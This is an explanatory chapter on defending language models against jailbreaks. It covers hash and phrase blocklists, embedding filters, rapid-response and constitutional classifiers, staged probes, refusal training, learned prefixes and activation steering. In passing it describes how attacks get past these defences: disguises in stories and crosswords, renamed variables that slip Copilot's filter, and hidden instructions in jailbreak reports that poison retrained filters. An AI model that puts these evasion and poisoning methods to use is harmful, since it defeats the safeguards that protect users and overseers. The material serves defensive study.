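Facebook also banned every copy, including excerpts in news reports and posts that condemned the killings. Daphne Keller's objection to the EU judgment, that filters can't recognise a lawful context, applies here too. A platform that wanted to allow news excerpts would have needed people to review the matches.

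When the picture had changed too much to match, Facebook tried comparing the soundtrack. An audio fingerprint records how the strength of different pitches changes over time. Filming a screen at an angle may distort the picture badly but leave the sound recognisable. Rosen described the technology as experimental.

Five months later, Facebook released its video fingerprint, TMK+PDQF, alongside PDQ. It converts each video to 15 frames per second, describes every frame with a version of PDQ, and then averages the descriptions. A plain average takes one kilobyte and allows a quick first comparison. Videos that pass get a second comparison, using 256 kilobytes of weighted averages that also reflect the order of the frames. Dalins and colleagues tried it on 3,366 videos. It matched files reliably after changes of format, size or compression. It also usually recognised a video with the first five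 seconds missing, but it missed most videos with a five-second title screen added at the front, though a viewer would barely notice either change.

### Shared lists

*Update on New Zealand* (2019) reports that Facebook shared more than 800 versions of the video with other companies through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body founded in 2017 that runs a shared database of hashes. Members exchange the hashes but not the material itself, so a small company can block a video it has never seen.

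By the end of 2024, the database held about 2.3 million hashes for some 408,000 distinct items, about 330,000 images and 78,000 videos, according to GIFCT (2025). Around 13% of the hashes were labelled with a particular attack. Christchurch accounted for 31% of those, or roughly 90,000 hashes, more than five years after the attack.

Sharing a list also spreads its mistakes. GIFCT lets members say whether they agree with one another's entries, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any feedback, nearly all of it in agreement. Each company decides under its own rules what to do about a match, so nothing is removed automatically. Members can also withdraw their hashes. One reason is that they no longer have the original file, because privacy law limits how long they may keep it. Without the original, nobody can check whether the entry was right or compute a new hash for a better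 algorithm.

Other lists cover child abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* records 317,101 images and videos added to the charity's hash list in one year. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025* describes a programme in which 31 companies share warning signs of child exploitation. In 2025 they shared 369,230 hashes and 32,729 keywords and prompts for generative AI, so companies already exchange lists of bad prompts as well as bad files. The Tech Coalition warns that some warning signs lose their value as offenders adapt. AI developers have begun to join these bodies, and GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) lists Anthropic among that year's new members.

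### Matching words

The simplest filter for a language model looks for an exact string, such as a sentence from a known jailbreak. It usually ignores capitalization and extra spaces, so it still matches after accidental changes, much as a perceptual hash still matches after a change of format. A regular expression describes many strings with one pattern. For example, "sixteen digits, with or without spaces" covers most payment card numbers, including ones that aren't on any list. Patterns work well for things with a fixed form, which a request in ordinary language doesn't have.

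A shop assistant would understand "Tell me the staff discount code" and "Which letters do employees type for cheaper prices?" as the same request, but the two sentences share no words. English has several words for most things, and a speaker can describe something without naming it. A filter that counts shared words would score the pair zero. It would give a very high score to the first sentence paired with "Never tell me the staff discount code", which contains all the same words but asks for the opposite.

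Reworded jailbreaks are harder for platforms to match than altered pictures. A cropped photograph still contains most of the original pixels, so a good enough hash can still match it, but a paraphrase may keep only the original's meaning.

Embeddings are an attempt to compare meanings directly. A language model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. To calculate it, a computer multiplies the two lists number by number, adds the products and divides the total by the length of each list (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). A result of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a result near 0 means they are largely unrelated.

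Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an invented example. Suppose the shop stores the English bedtime-story prompt as (3, 4), and the Portuguese version comes out as (4, 3). The products are 12 and 12, and their sum is 24. Both lists have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5), or 0.96. A parent's request for a storybook becomes (0, 5) and scores 0.8 against the stored prompt, because it also involves bedtime and stories. A customer's request for the code inside a crossword becomes (5, 0) and scores 0.6.

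With a threshold of 0.9, the shop blocks the translation and allows the parent's message, which a list of English phrases could not do. But it misses the crossword prompt, and loosening the threshold wouldn't help because the filter would block the parent's message first. The parent's message shares a topic with the stored prompt, while the crossword prompt shares only its purpose. In the terms used earlier, embeddings can match prompts with the same meaning, but not prompts that share only a method. Storing the crossword prompt as well would block it, but the shop would still miss the next new disguise.

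### Filters on the answer

The shop has been matching the customer's message, which can be reworded endlessly. It could instead check each answer for the code, which has only one form, before sending it. This would stop the story, translation and crossword attempts, as long as the model wrote the code out normally.

GitHub tried something similar with Copilot, its programming assistant, which had learned from public code and sometimes reproduced it. Users could switch on a filter that withheld any suggestion overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested the filter on a famous short function from the video game Quake. The filter blocked the completion when they gave Copilot the function's original opening lines. When they changed the variable names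 in those lines to French, Copilot completed the function with French names throughout, and the filter found no match.

GitHub had not published how its filter worked, so the researchers built a stricter one, MemFree. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a phrase of a set length that also appears in the training data. If so, the model must choose a different token.

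Checking every phrase against 800 gigabytes of training text would normally be far too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact index that always matches a phrase it has stored but occasionally matches one it hasn't. The index was 1.6 gigabytes when it stored only ten-token phrases that appeared more than once. It would have needed 40.5 gigabytes to include those that appeared only once.

MemFree stopped models from exactly copying the phrases in its index, but they then produced near-copies, without being asked to evade the filter. They changed punctuation, misspelled words or wrote "&" for "and", and a human reader would have considered the result nearly identical to the original. The filter caused these changes by blocking the most likely next token. The model then chose the next most likely one, which was often a trivial variation, and continued with the memorised text.

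Phrase length works like the threshold for images. If MemFree looks for very short phrases, it blocks ordinary expressions, and if it looks for long ones, memorised passages with an occasional change get through. Ippolito and colleagues also counted memorised text in models without a filter, using a looser test of similarity. In the worst case they found twice as much as with an exact comparison, though they warn that their test may overcount or undercount.

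These were 2022 models, and Copilot has changed models since then. The weakness probably remains. Ippolito and colleagues explain that Copilot was capable enough to adopt a new style while reciting from memory, and later models are better at following a requested style.

OpenAI used a much blunter output filter in ChatGPT. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write certain people's names. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, lists six, including David Mayer, Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood. Hood is an Australian mayor about whom ChatGPT had invented damaging claims in 2023, and several of the others had also complained about false statements. Benj Edwards, a reporter at Ars Technica, traced the filter to April 2023 and the dispute with Hood. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* called this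 speculation, and Edwards defended his account in the article's comments.

The filter looked for names, not the false claims about them. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes chats that ended when the names came up in any context. ChatGPT couldn't summarise an article by Turley or help someone else named David Mayer. The filter also gave only partial protection, because a false story about "the mayor" of a particular town can identify him without using his name. It applied only to the ChatGPT apps, and Willison notes that developers using the same models through OpenAI's programming interface were unaffected.

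### Targets that suit matching

Matching works best when there is a fixed item to compare with and that item is unwelcome wherever it appears. Known images of child abuse meet both conditions, and so does the shop's discount code, which the assistant never has a good reason to write. Song lyrics are fixed but not always unwelcome, since a critic may quote a line. A filter can allow for that by looking only for long passages. Personal names are a poor target because almost every use of a name is harmless.

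Blocking the exact text of a published jailbreak is useful even though rewording defeats the filter, because many people who find a prompt on a forum probably paste it in unchanged. Similarly, most people who spread the Christchurch video passed on an existing copy. Developers can also learn from a match that the prompt is circulating.

A list also keeps working when the model changes. If the shop had been checking answers for its discount code, the check would have stopped the leak on the new model too. The developer has to apply the list to every product that uses the model, which OpenAI apparently did not do with its list of names. The developer should also keep the original prompts, because embeddings from different models can't be compared, and a change of embedding model means computing the whole list again.

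Matching does little against a false accusation or a method such as hiding a request in a story. To block those, the developer needs a filter that can generalise from a few examples, such as a trained classifier.

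## Training filters to catch variants of a known jailbreak

A trained classifier can block a message even if it doesn't resemble anything on a blocklist. It scores how likely each message is to be an attack, based on patterns in its training examples. Training usually takes thousands of examples, but a developer who has just received a jailbreak report may have only one. Developers therefore have a language model write the rest.

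The online shop could turn its one bedtime-story prompt into a filter in four steps:

1. It asks a language model for hundreds of new prompts that use the same trick, in other words and languages and with other aims, such as getting the suppliers' prices.
2. It mixes these with about as many ordinary messages, including parents' requests for storybooks, and labels each one as an attack or harmless.
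3. It trains a classifier on the mixture, so that attacks get high scores and ordinary messages get low ones.
4. It chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks every message that scores above it.

The ordinary messages matter as much as the attacks, because without the parents' requests the classifier could do well in training by giving a high score to anything that mentions a story.

To choose the threshold, the developer decides how many false positives it can accept. If it can accept one in 1,000, it scores 10,000 ordinary messages and sets the threshold so that only ten exceed it. Then it counts how many attacks score above that threshold. Better training widens the gap between the scores of attacks and ordinary messages, so the filter catches more attacks at the same false positive rate. Developers accept more false positives on some products than on others. Anthropic, for instance, gave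 the classifiers on Fable 5 a larger safety margin than those on its other models.

### One example of each attack

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* and built a benchmark to test it. They had noticed that people publicly broke even the best new defences within hours of release. A developer might therefore do better to watch for new jailbreaks and quickly block the whole family each one belongs to.

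The benchmark uses six published jailbreak strategies. One encodes the request in a cipher, and another leads up to it over several turns of conversation. Each strategy has three sets of attacks, each built from 100 harmful requests that don't appear in the other sets. The first set supplies the examples the defender has seen. The second uses the same strategy on new requests. The third uses an altered version of the strategy, such as a cipher the defender hasn't seen.

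A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write further attacks. It summarised the trick in the example, then applied it to a different harmful request. Many of the results were poor. In one case, the model was supposed to write a request for a bomb but wrote one for a device to warn the neighbours in an emergency.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using this material:

- A language model writes a regular expression for each attack and revises it until it matches the attack but none of a set of harmless prompts.
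- A simple statistical model learns to separate attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
- An existing classifier stays as it is, but sees the five most similar stored attacks before it judges a new message.
- A language model writes a short reminder about ethical principles, which the system adds to the user's message to neutralise the attack.
- An existing classifier gets further training, known as fine-tuning, on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts.

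Fine-tuning worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% (more than 240-fold) on new requests that used the same strategies, and by 93.6% (more than 15-fold) on the altered strategies. Regular expressions also cut the rate more than 15-fold on the unaltered strategies, but both they and embeddings lost much more of their effect on the altered ones.

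These percentages mean that of 1,000 attacks that used to succeed, about 4 would still get through in unaltered form and about 64 in altered form, so changing the strategy makes an attack roughly 16 times as likely to get through. The classifier had evidently learned something about each trick, since it stopped most of the altered attacks, but it had also learned the particular form of the trick it was trained on.

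The 15-fold figure also comes only from altered attacks in the six families that the defender already had examples of, so it doesn't show what would happen with a new family of jailbreaks. No one adjusted the attacks after seeing the filter, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the method works may be able to design around it.

The number of variants made a large difference. Fine-tuning without any variants left an average attack success rate of 12% across both kinds of test, while fine-tuning with 1,000 attempts per strategy left about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants reduced the rate by only about 40%, and the rate didn't fall steadily across the models in between. A developer in a hurry should probably generate more variants before looking for a better model to write them.

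Peng and colleagues set the fine-tuned filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate where it had been before training, and measured only a small increase on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. But they had also taken the harmless training prompts from WildChat, and the classifier had probably never trained on it before. The increase may therefore have been small partly because the classifier had adapted to that kind of message. A company whose customers write differently could see more false positives.

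The method also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack, and on that attack not doing too much damage. Peng and colleagues consider it better suited to harms that take a long series of exchanges than to harms that take a single answer. The speed of the response matters too. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, includes such a rapid-response plan. Adjusting a classifier often takes one to ten days, while fixing a flaw that needs a new kind of defence takes weeks to months.

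### Looking up examples instead of retraining

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, object that repeated fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model forget other things it has learned. They leave the model unchanged and keep a library of harmful prompts, each paired with a safe reply. When a user sends a message, the system finds the stored prompts with the most similar embeddings, usually four, and places them and their replies before the message. The model's input therefore includes several refusals of similar requests. To respond to a new jailbreak, the developer adds examples of it to the library.

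A wrong match does less harm here than in the shop's embedding filter, because it only adds some irrelevant examples and the model can still answer the parent.

Chen and colleagues started with a library of 50,000 harmful prompts and added 100 examples of each of three jailbreaks. Averaged over three small open models, the success rate fell from 13.3% to zero for a translation attack, from 58.3% to 9.7% for a second attack, and from 53.4% to 20.4% for a third. The third attack still sometimes worked because the models complied even when the lookup found the right examples. In a separate test of that attack, the lookup found the right examples nearly every time once the library held 8 to 16 of them.

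Scores on general knowledge, mathematics and programming stayed about the same on average. These tests contain few questions that sound dangerous but aren't, so they are weak evidence about overblocking. The lookup increased the time to process the knowledge test from 49 to 81 seconds and nearly doubled memory use, because the model that computed the embeddings was about as large as the models it protected. The relative overhead would be smaller for a large commercial model.

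The objection to Rapid Response is weaker than it sounds. Peng and colleagues' best method fine-tunes a separate classifier, so it can't erase anything the model that answers users has learned. They also tested a method similar to the library, the classifier that is given five similar attacks, and it did worse than fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues compared their system with two fixed safety prompts but not with a fine-tuned classifier. The library's real advantages are that a developer can add an entry within minutes, use it with several models and delete it if it causes trouble.

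### Starting from written rules

Both methods start only after an attack, whereas Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from a written description of what to block, which the company calls a constitution. In the chemistry example from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the rules forbid help with acquiring, purifying or scaling up restricted chemicals, but permit lists of common medicines, the properties of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. Under the four definitions of a jailbreak discussed earlier, Constitutional Classifiers target the harmful capability, while Rapid Response targets the method.

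A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each rule. Other steps translate and paraphrase these and wrap them in known jailbreaks, and an automated red-teaming system generates more jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues add a large pool of harmless material and train the separate prompt and answer classifiers on the combined data. The answer classifier updates its score after every token and can stop the answer partway through, so users don't have to wait for it to check the whole text.

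Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. One seemed to, but the jailbreak relied on a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had signaled the system to stop.

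The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, which is too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version with more rules about harmless content, smaller classifiers and new thresholds. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In an automated test with thousands of attacks about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The best-known results therefore come from two different systems, because the prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attack but the second version had been tested only against automated attacks.

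A later public challenge, also on classifiers that Anthropic did not deploy, showed that determined people could get through. By Anthropic's count, 339 participants got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, but only four did so on all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, which is an obstacle for a casual user but not for a well-funded group. Sharma and colleagues expected further testing to reveal more weaknesses, and they listed rapid response among the defences that should be used alongside the classifiers.

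### Screening in stages

Running a large classifier on every conversation wastes compute, because nearly all conversations are harmless. In the 2026 successor to this system, Cunningham and colleagues run a check that uses much less compute before the large classifier. This first check can flag harmless conversations fairly often, because flagged conversations get a closer look rather than a refusal. But an attack it misses never reaches the second stage, so they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

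In the final version, the low-compute check is a linear probe, the simple activation monitor described earlier. It scores an answer while the model is still writing it, so one strange token could cut off a harmless reply. To prevent this, Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, but two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph before one turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that shared opening. The researchers gave more weight to the parts of each exchange that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so that it could score the opening as harmless in both cases.

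The probe sent about 5.5% of real traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the larger classifier. For example, if positive scores mean harmful, a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −2 give 0.55 × 4 − 0.45 × 2, or 1.3, so a strongly positive probe score can outweigh a mildly negative classifier score. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

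Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with their own version of the 2025 one:

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found by red-teamers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
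| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves a lot of computing. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model. Its gain in security over the two previous designs is less certain, because the comparison relies on very few discovered weaknesses. Even if the final system were no better than the two-stage one, red-teamers would have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one weakness in the estimated 1,736 hours they spent on it. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, though with considerable effort.

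The refusal figures also need care. Anthropic says the final system refuses 87% fewer harmless queries than the original, comparing a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38-percentage-point increase reported in 2025. The older figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. Compared with the 2025 design as Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it, the final system refused about a third fewer harmless queries, and both intermediate designs refused fewer than the final one.

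OpenAI uses a similar arrangement. The pause-and-check system described earlier for GPT-6 Astra first appeared in July 2026 with GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), activation classifiers run on Sol and Terra, and all three models have a two-stage monitor. The first stage only checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model reasons about which category of threat the answer falls into, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. A subject is probably easier to recognise than the signs of an attack that Anthropic's first stage looks for, but many more innocent conversations will go on to the second stage.

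On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's monitor caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases and 80.6% of the harmful cybersecurity cases. The model's own refusals and the checks on accounts might still have stopped some of the cybersecurity cases the monitor missed.

OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching for universal jailbreaks and used the best one to repair its safeguards. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks under this jailbreak, compared with 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of the tasks before the repairs and none afterward.

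The first pair of numbers matters because jailbreaks often make a model less capable, which limits the harm an attacker can do even without a defense. Cunningham and colleagues found that a model's score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one disguise and 49% with another. OpenAI's jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability. The final zero applies only to that jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests.

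Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and OpenAI acknowledges that they also interfere with legitimate work. OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model, much as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

### Poisoned reports

A developer who retrains a filter on reported jailbreaks is training it on text that attackers wrote. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can exploit this by hiding instructions for the model that writes the variants inside working jailbreaks. A reviewer who tested such a report would see an ordinary jailbreak, but the model would follow the hidden instructions and produce training examples of the attacker's choosing, all labelled as attacks.

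The attacker needs only a few poisoned reports, because the step that turns each report into many examples multiplies those too. In the experiments, 18 poisoned reports were enough to corrupt about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples.

Huang and colleagues used this to damage the filter in two ways. In some experiments, they made it block harmless messages of a chosen kind. One poisoned classifier blocked 98% of questions about professional law, and another blocked 95% of harmless messages that mentioned ChatGPT but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. In other experiments, they taught the filter to treat an unrelated theme as a sign of safety. Harmful requests with that theme added then got past the filter up to 96% of the time. Adding the theme also worked for jailbreaks from the same families that the filter had just trained on.

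Either kind of damage can undo a fix. If a filter starts blocking lawyers, the developer may loosen its threshold or withdraw it, and old jailbreaks will work again. The hidden theme is worse because the fix still appears to work. The filter blocks the original jailbreak and its variants when the developer reruns them, and only the attacker knows that adding the theme gets them through. A regression suite wouldn't reveal the problem unless one of its stored attacks happened to contain the theme.

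Overblocking is easier to detect, but the overall refusal rate may barely change if the filter overblocks only a narrow set of messages. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of all traffic and one message in 10,000 mentions a certain company. If the filter begins to block every one of those messages, the overall rate rises only to 0.06%. To notice the change, the developer would have to compare refusals before and after retraining separately for many subjects, formats and names.

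Huang and colleagues tried two protections. A language model that inspected each report before the writing step missed about 10% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the clean ones. It missed 24% of the best-disguised type. Removing the hidden instructions was harder than finding them. The model deleted the entire report in 35% of the cases it caught and left traces of the instructions in 56%. A developer who can spare a few reports would do better to discard suspicious ones than to clean them.

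The other protection was to write the variants with a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it is given. In the one case they tried, this cut false positives on legal questions from 98% to zero. But the hidden instructions were fixed texts written by hand. Other researchers have since broken the same protective training with attacks that adapt to it, and Huang and colleagues expect such attacks could eventually take over any writing model. A simpler paraphrasing program might be harder to hijack, but it would probably write worse variants.

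They conclude that a rapid-response system can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to tampering. Their experiments don't fully support this, since the resistant model did stop the attack they gave it. They also used Meta's open classifier and Google's Gemini models rather than the system of a developer that uses rapid response, and such a developer may check its training data in ways that outsiders can't see. The risk of tampering grows as more strangers' reports go straight into training. A developer that opens a public channel for jailbreak reports, as Anthropic has, can reduce this risk by having someone read the generated examples before the filter trains on them.

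## Changing the model itself so that it refuses

A separate classifier doesn't change the model behind it, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifier still works. A developer can also change the model so that it refuses the request itself. Further refusal training changes the model's weights. A small add-on module leaves those weights unchanged and adds extra parameters, while activation steering shifts the model's activations as it runs.

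### Further refusal training

In the simplest repair, a developer collects the prompts that got through, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model to make those refusals more likely. Preference training, a common alternative, uses a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad. As when training a classifier, the developer also includes ordinary requests, here paired with helpful answers.

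*Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) automates both finding jailbreaks and training a model to refuse them. One model generates jailbreaks, and the successful ones go into a growing collection. The defending model then trains on refusals to everything in the collection, along with 20,000 ordinary conversations and a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Counting a success if any of eight attempts worked, the attacker succeeded on 73% of harmful requests at first and on 7% after the defender's training.

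In the first round, the most common kind of successful jailbreak made up about a quarter of the successes. In the second round its share was below 5%, and the attacker relied on other kinds. Wang and colleagues retrained the original model each time, rather than the one they had just repaired, to limit the forgetting that repeated training can cause.

### A learned prefix

The online shop stopped its leak for a while by adding a line to the assistant's instructions. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, train a numerical version of such a line. Before a language model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a list of numbers. The patch adds 50 more lists to the front of every prompt. These lists don't have to correspond to real words, and only they change during training. For Llama 2, they add 0.003% to the number of trained values.

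Arif and colleagues start with a prefix made of the numbers that represent a short written instruction, such as a request for safe responses. They train the prefix until the model imitates the answers of a safer reference model, then use preference training to favour the safer model's answers over the original's. The first stage alone produced fluent text that was barely safer, and the second alone produced safer but less fluent text.

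They tested the method with 320 harmful requests on three models that they had deliberately made too compliant. Without a patch, 68% to 70% of the requests succeeded. A plain written instruction reduced this to between 28% and 57%, depending on the model, and the learned prefix reduced it to zero.

However, a prefix that made the model refuse everything would also score zero, and Arif and colleagues didn't test this patch on harmless requests. They did test general knowledge after applying a different patch, one against toxic language, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Two Llama models lost less than one percentage point. The score of a third model, Aya-23, fell from 49.4% to 44.0% overall and from 66% to 52% on computer security questions.

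The prefix took about 1.7 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train, while the safer reference model had taken about 96. This comparison understates the work the prefix requires, because the safer model has to be trained before the prefix can imitate it. A fairer comparison is with LoRA, another add-on, which inserts small matrices into the model's layers. Trained on the same data, LoRA took 2.3 hours and reduced toxicity slightly more (by 73%, against 69%). However, it slowed the model by 24%, while the prefix slowed it by 2.5%.

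The prefix is also a file of under 5 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model, so a company that runs its own copy can install the patch in seconds. The company can remove the patch just as quickly if it causes problems. An attacker who controls the copy can remove it too, so the patch doesn't protect against that kind of attacker.

### Activation steering

Steering relies on the finding that a model's activations differ in a fairly consistent way between refusing and complying. A developer can run the model on the same prompts, once with a refusing ending and once with a complying one, and compare the activations. The main difference gives a refusal direction. While the model answers a user, the system adds a multiple of this direction to the activations in some of the model's layers.

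In an invented example, a model's activations might be just two numbers, (5, 1), and the second might rise when the model is about to refuse. The refusal direction is (0, 1). Adding it with a strength of 3 gives (5, 4), and the model refuses. If the strength is too low, the jailbreak still works, and if it is too high, the model may refuse harmless requests, such as one for a soup recipe.

Some methods therefore adjust the steering strength to the prompt. They may steer only when the activations resemble those of known harmful requests, or learn a correction that is close to zero for harmless requests.

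| | Refusal training | Learned prefix | Activation steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The weights | Extra input before each prompt | The activations during each answer |
| Preparation | Hours to days of training | About two hours, given a safer model to imitate | Recording activations on a hundred to a few thousand prompts, then a search for the right strength |
| How to undo it | Restore the old weights | Remove the prefix | Switch it off |
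| Main side effects | Forgetting and overblocking | Some loss of knowledge in one of three models | Overblocking, sometimes a large loss of knowledge |

### Why a repair may be shallow

A repaired model may refuse the test prompts for the wrong reason. It may have learned to begin its answers in a certain way, or to react to certain words, without learning much about the prompts' harmful purpose.

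Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied the opening words of models' answers in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On a set of harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests. When they made its answers start with various refusal phrases, that share fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. The model had learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions.

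Safety training can make a model look safe in tests by changing only how its answers begin. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of a harmful opening multiplied by the probability of continuing from that opening. If both are 0.8, the result is 0.64. Lowering only the first to 0.001 reduces the result to 0.0008. But if an attack gets the model past the opening, the model still continues the harmful answer 80% of the time. Qi and colleagues compared trained and untrained models token by token and found most of the difference in the first few tokens of the answer.

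Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why training concentrates at the start of a refusal. Training makes a larger correction for a token the less probable the model considered it. If the untrained model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the error is 0.98. After that token, the model may already give the next one a probability of 0.9, so the error is only 0.1 and the rest of the refusal changes the model little. Their proof assumes that the probabilities of the later tokens come close to 1. The probabilities they measured were closer to one half, so real models probably show a weaker form of the effect.

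Qi and colleagues tried to deepen the training with 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then breaks off into a refusal. Attacks that control how the answer begins had succeeded between 42% and 57% of the time, and after this training they succeeded less than 5% of the time. The success rate of another kind of attack fell from 37% to 18% on the same requests. The model became slightly less useful, winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model instead of 51.8%.

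The order of training also matters. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall as the standard method did. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training usually has little effect.

Deeper training may still only postpone the problem. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found that it moved the failure further into the answer without removing it, and they saw the same weakness in a 2025 commercial model. Lyu and colleagues add that an answer can turn harmful even after a long refusal. They propose training models to return to a refusal from any point in the answer.

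Zhang and colleagues noticed that a model's activations often indicate harm even when its words do not. At intervals during an answer, their system inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and reads the activations at that position. A linear probe on those activations stopped nearly all harmful answers, however long they had already run, without changing the weights. The model had apparently learned to recognise the harm, but its training had tied refusal to the start of the answer.

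A repair can also depend on the words of the request. *DELMAN* (2025) describes a method that edits the model's weights so that particular harmful words lead to a refusal. The edit is also designed to preserve the model's answer when somebody merely asks what such a word means. Average attack success on one weakly protected model, Vicuna, fell from 82% to 7%. Some of the protection extended to categories of harm that the edit hadn't targeted, perhaps because the model represents many harmful words in similar ways. But the edit may work less well against a reworded request that avoids the targeted words.

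### What PatchBench measures

*PatchBench*, released in October 2026, tests whether a repair covers close variants of an attack without affecting similar harmless requests. Its creators started with 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, removed duplicates and unsuitable prompts by hand, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. A classifier picked out 6,380 responses that were unsafe and actually answered the request. A language model ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and people reviewed the top 200 for each model and kept 50 of them. The final set contains 400 verified failures, mostly about weapons and cyberattacks.

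For each failure, another language model writes 29 further prompts:

- **Nineteen harmful variants** keep the purpose of the original. They include ten paraphrases, two translations, and seven versions with changed punctuation, capitals or spelling.
- **Ten harmless neighbours** should get an answer. Five keep the form of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five use its alarming words in an innocent question.

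The harmful neighbour correction score is the percentage of harmful prompts that the repaired model refuses, counting the original and its 19 variants. The benign neighbour preservation score is the percentage of harmless neighbours that it doesn't refuse. A perfect repair would score 100 on both.

PatchBench tested four steering methods. AST always adds the same refusal direction. CAST adds it only when the activations resemble those of known harmful requests. AdaSteer varies the strength for each prompt and uses a second direction to offset unnecessary refusals. AlphaSteer learns a correction designed to have no effect on harmless prompts. In each pair below, the first number is the percentage of harmful prompts refused and the second is the percentage of harmless neighbours not refused.

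| Model | No repair | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |

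Each group was built around a prompt that had worked, but rewording an attack sometimes makes it fail, so the models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts even without a repair.

The refusal rate on harmful prompts can be misleading on its own. With AST, Gemma 4B refused 87.1% of the harmful prompts but answered only 142 of the 500 harmless neighbours (28.4%), down from 494 before. AdaSteer refused slightly more of the harmful prompts on the same model and still answered 86.7% of the harmless ones, so most of AST's damage was avoidable.

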